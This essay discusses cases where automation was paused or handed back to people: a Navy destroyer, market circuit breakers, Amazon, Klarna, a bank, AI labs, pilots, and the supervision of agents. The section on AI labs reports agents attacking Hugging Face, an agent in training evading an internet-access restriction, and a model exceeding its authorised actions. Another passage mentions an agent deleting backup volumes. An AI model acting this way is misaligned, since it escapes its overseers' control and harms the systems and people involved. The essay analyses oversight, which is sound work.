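The crew steered the ship and set its speed on touchscreens, which could pass control from one station on the bridge to another. The helmsman was struggling to do both jobs, so the captain ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. The crew accidentally transferred the steering too, and the helmsman thought the steering had failed. The controls for the two propellers had also become unlinked, so when the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only one propeller slowed, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The screens worked as designed, but the sailors didn't understand what the transfer had done.

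USNI News (2019) reports that the Navy then surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and decided to put physical throttles and traditional steering controls back on its destroyers. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, it first had to develop and test the new hardware and software and prepare the training, so it scheduled the first installation for summer 2020, almost three years after the collision. The Navy seems to have meant the change to last, since TechSpot reports that it also planned to build a new destroyer, the USS Ted Stevens, with physical throttles.

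The survey measured what sailors liked, not how many mistakes they would make. Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* quotes the NTSB's finding that the root cause was the Navy's lack of oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. New throttles don't fix the training or the procedures, though Stars and Stripes describes them as part of a wider overhaul of bridges across the fleet.

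The Navy gave sailors controls they could understand, which people need before they can use the authority they already have. It didn't take a decision back from a machine, because sailors steered the McCain before the change and would still steer it afterwards.

### Halting the market

After the Flash Crash of May 2010, American regulators made it easier to stop trading. Within weeks, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's share whose price moved by 10% in five minutes. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

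Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the drop in the Flash Crash was slightly smaller than that. Under the new rule, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

These rules have lasted, and they halted the whole market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. But on 24 August 2015 the price bands caused almost 1,300 pauses, many in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders found it harder to value a fund when they couldn't trade some of the shares inside it.

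China's attempt went much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a full closure after a 7% fall. Both took effect on the first day of trading and again three days later, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. The thresholds were so close together that the first halt gave investors a reason to sell quickly before the second trapped them, which shows that a badly designed pause can speed up the process it is supposed to stop.

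A circuit breaker pauses trading for a few minutes so that people can check whether the prices make sense and switch off faulty programs. Automated trading then resumes, so the pause doesn't return trading to human control.

### Extra reviews at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site had four serious outages in about a week in early March 2026. During the worst one, customers couldn't check out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Accounts conflict about what Amazon did next.

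The Financial Times reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, and The Decoder repeated the claim in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon told Rogelberg (*Proceed with caution*, 2026) that it has no such requirement, and it published a statement saying that reports of new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools are false.

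Internal documents nevertheless describe some tightening of controls on changes. Roytburg cites a note in which the executive in charge of the site promised "controlled friction" for changes to its most critical parts. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

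These accounts could all be broadly accurate except for the Financial Times's claim about seniority. If NDTV's description is right, human review increased for everyone who changes a critical system, including those making AI-assisted changes, but the rule wasn't specific to people who use AI.

The 90-day limit makes this look temporary. To show that it worked, Amazon would have to publish the number of changes and outages before, during and after the reset. Fewer outages alone wouldn't be enough, because engineers who need two reviews probably make fewer changes.

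More review also takes up experienced people's time. A company that cuts staff because it expects AI to save work may later need some of them to check the AI's work. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, but Roytburg reports that the first 14,000 were mostly middle managers, so the cuts don't show that Amazon lacked reviewers.

### Staff who came back

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so customers could always speak to a person.

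In its partial reversal, Klarna gave customers a way to reach a person but left most of the work with the AI assistant. Later that year, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The workers' union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it still needed the jobs and offered to let the workers stay.

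The bank could reverse its decision within weeks because it still had people who knew the work, while Klarna had to recruit. Either company might have failed to act if the harm had been hard to see. The bank's workers also had a union to make their case.

### Pauses at AI laboratories

AI laboratories also stopped some of their own systems in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a similar response at Anthropic, which halted hacking tests run with outside organisations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

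OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, and the company then stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reports up to early October don't mention a restart.

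Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Cancelling a release is much easier than withdrawing a model that customers already rely on.

The laboratory did not announce in any of these cases that people would take over the agents' work. A pause limits further damage and gives engineers time to add safeguards, but it isn't enough for an organisation that needs the work done the next morning.

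| Reversal | What changed | Who did the work afterwards | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | Physical controls replaced touchscreens | Sailors, as before | Planned as permanent |
| American markets | Trading stops after large price moves | Mostly the same programs, after a pause | Yes |
| Chinese markets | The same, with thresholds close together | Mostly the same traders, after a halt | No: four trading days |
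| Amazon | Reportedly two reviews for critical changes | Engineers and AI tools, with more checking | Planned for 90 days |
| Klarna | Customers could reach a person again | Some new staff, but still mostly AI | Partly |
| Commonwealth Bank | The bank cancelled 45 job cuts | The existing staff | Unclear |
| OpenAI, August | Some training stopped | Nobody | No: training resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Most work with its strongest models stopped | Nobody | Unclear |

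### What people need when they take over

The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro had to return work to people without warning in March 2019, when ransomware locked its computers. Some plants switched to manual operation with printed instructions, and according to the BBC, retired workers who remembered the old methods came back to help. Ten years later, such workers might not have been available. The company survived, but the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars.

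People who take over also need to know what the system did. The best source is a log that the system can't edit and that records its actions rather than its own account of them. Without one, people may undo the wrong change and make the fault worse, as Knight Capital did. They also need a usable state to return to. Staff at PocketOS's customers knew how to hand over a rental car, but for a day they had no record of who had booked one.

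A team needs to rehearse its fallback procedure as well as write it down, because rehearsals often uncover problems that nobody expected. If the online shop's team had practised restoring its data from backups, it would probably have noticed that the backups were on volumes the agent could delete, even if nobody understood the agent or the access key.

### Flying by hand

Airlines have decades of experience keeping people ready to take over from automation. In January 2013 the FAA told American airlines that pilots' errors in manual flying had increased, and that constant use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce the skills needed to fly by hand. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights when they weren't busy, and to include manual flying in training.

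Airlines could ignore this advice. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was in a poor position to know how often pilots flew by hand. Since March 2019, however, rules have required US airline pilots to practise handling some emergencies by hand in a simulator, including the loss of reliable speed readings, which came before the crash of Air France Flight 447.

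Studies of pilots suggest that practice matters, but that different skills fade at different rates. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land several times a working day, flew more precisely than long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to these jobs, and the two groups normally fly different aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

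In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' skills in controlling the aircraft and reading its instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their thoughts wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

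If the same pattern holds in software, a programmer who hasn't written code for a year could still fix a line but might struggle to work out which line to fix. A useful drill would therefore make her diagnose a fault without the agent's help. Half a day of this a month would take about 2.5% of her working time. Nobody knows whether that is enough, because the studies of pilots compared people with different histories and didn't test a practice schedule.

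Aviation also shows that people may not use their authority to intervene. If an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too high, its pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and try again, and many airlines promise not to punish them for it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, found that pilots abandoned only about 3% of such approaches. Most of the others ended in a safe landing, which probably taught the pilots that continuing was fine. Similarly, the supervisor of an AI agent that runs overnight could have a written promise of no blame and a stop button, and still hesitate to press it because nothing bad happened after the last 50 warnings.

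### Support for people who supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose several changes to the software that people use to supervise agents. For an important decision, the supervisor could record her own answer before seeing the agent's. The agent could group related changes so that she reviews a complete piece of work instead of fragments. At a risky step, the software could prompt her to state which assumption her approval depends on.

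Researchers have tested the first of these ideas, but not on AI agents. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who were given the advice with an explanation, though they still accepted some. They tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a software company that competes on customer satisfaction has a reason to leave those designs out.

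The online shop's programmer couldn't write her own answer to 200 requests a day, but she could do it for the one or two that are irreversible, where an independent opinion matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that supervisors take enforced breaks, share long tasks in shifts, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Nobody who benefits from having an agent's work approved would review it, and employers would drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. These measures don't rely on supervisors noticing their own fatigue. But a company with three programmers can't easily find a reviewer who has no stake in finishing the work.

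Another proposal is to monitor the supervisors. If they spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, they may have stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to appear attentive without being so. A programmer who knows her employer times her reviews can leave each request open for 30 seconds while she reads something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* leaves testing the full set of proposals to future research.

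### Planting errors

Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors, which is a more direct test of attention. Airports have done this for years. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later work, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced this problem. Seeing a planted error every day may therefore keep a reviewer looking for real ones, though nobody has shown that this works with AI agents.

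Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones a reviewer missed. If she is equally likely to catch either kind, then

real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors caught

Suppose the shop plants one harmless error in every 100 requests. At 200 requests a day, the programmer sees 20 planted errors in ten working days. If she catches five of them and finds ten real errors, the estimate is 10 × 20 / 5 = 40 real errors, so she has missed about 30.

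The estimate is rough. A reviewer who catches a quarter of planted errors on average could easily catch between two and nine out of 20 by chance. If the reviewer also found ten real errors, the estimated total could be anywhere from 22 to 100. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. They probably are, because the team can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

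*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such tests to check a company's claims about its agents. Testers would occasionally replace an agent's proposal with a wrong one and intercept it before it could do harm. If reviewers approved almost everything without thinking, the company could no longer describe the agent as working under human approval, regardless of its settings. The paper is a working draft and reports no results from real reviewers.

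### Letting an agent earn more freedom

Weber and Taneja's apprentice scheme is a form of graduated autonomy, in which people supervise an agent less closely as it proves reliable. Many developers and regulators now favour this general approach.

Some products already vary supervision by the kind of action. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks. A good record didn't loosen these limits, so they show that developers can build such controls, but not that an agent's record is a good guide to when it should have more freedom.

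A scheme that lets agents gain autonomy also needs a plan for when they fail. Hsu and colleagues define each level of autonomy partly by who or what takes over. At one level, the agent asks a person for help, and they identify this handoff as the main source of risk. At the highest level, the system puts itself into a safe state that engineers have tested, then notifies a person. Hsu and colleagues argue that this can be safer than relying on a supervisor who has stopped paying attention.

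The online shop's safe state could be simple. When the disks fill up at night, the agent would stop writing new data, leave every volume alone and call the programmer. The shop might be offline until she wakes up, but she would still have the backups.
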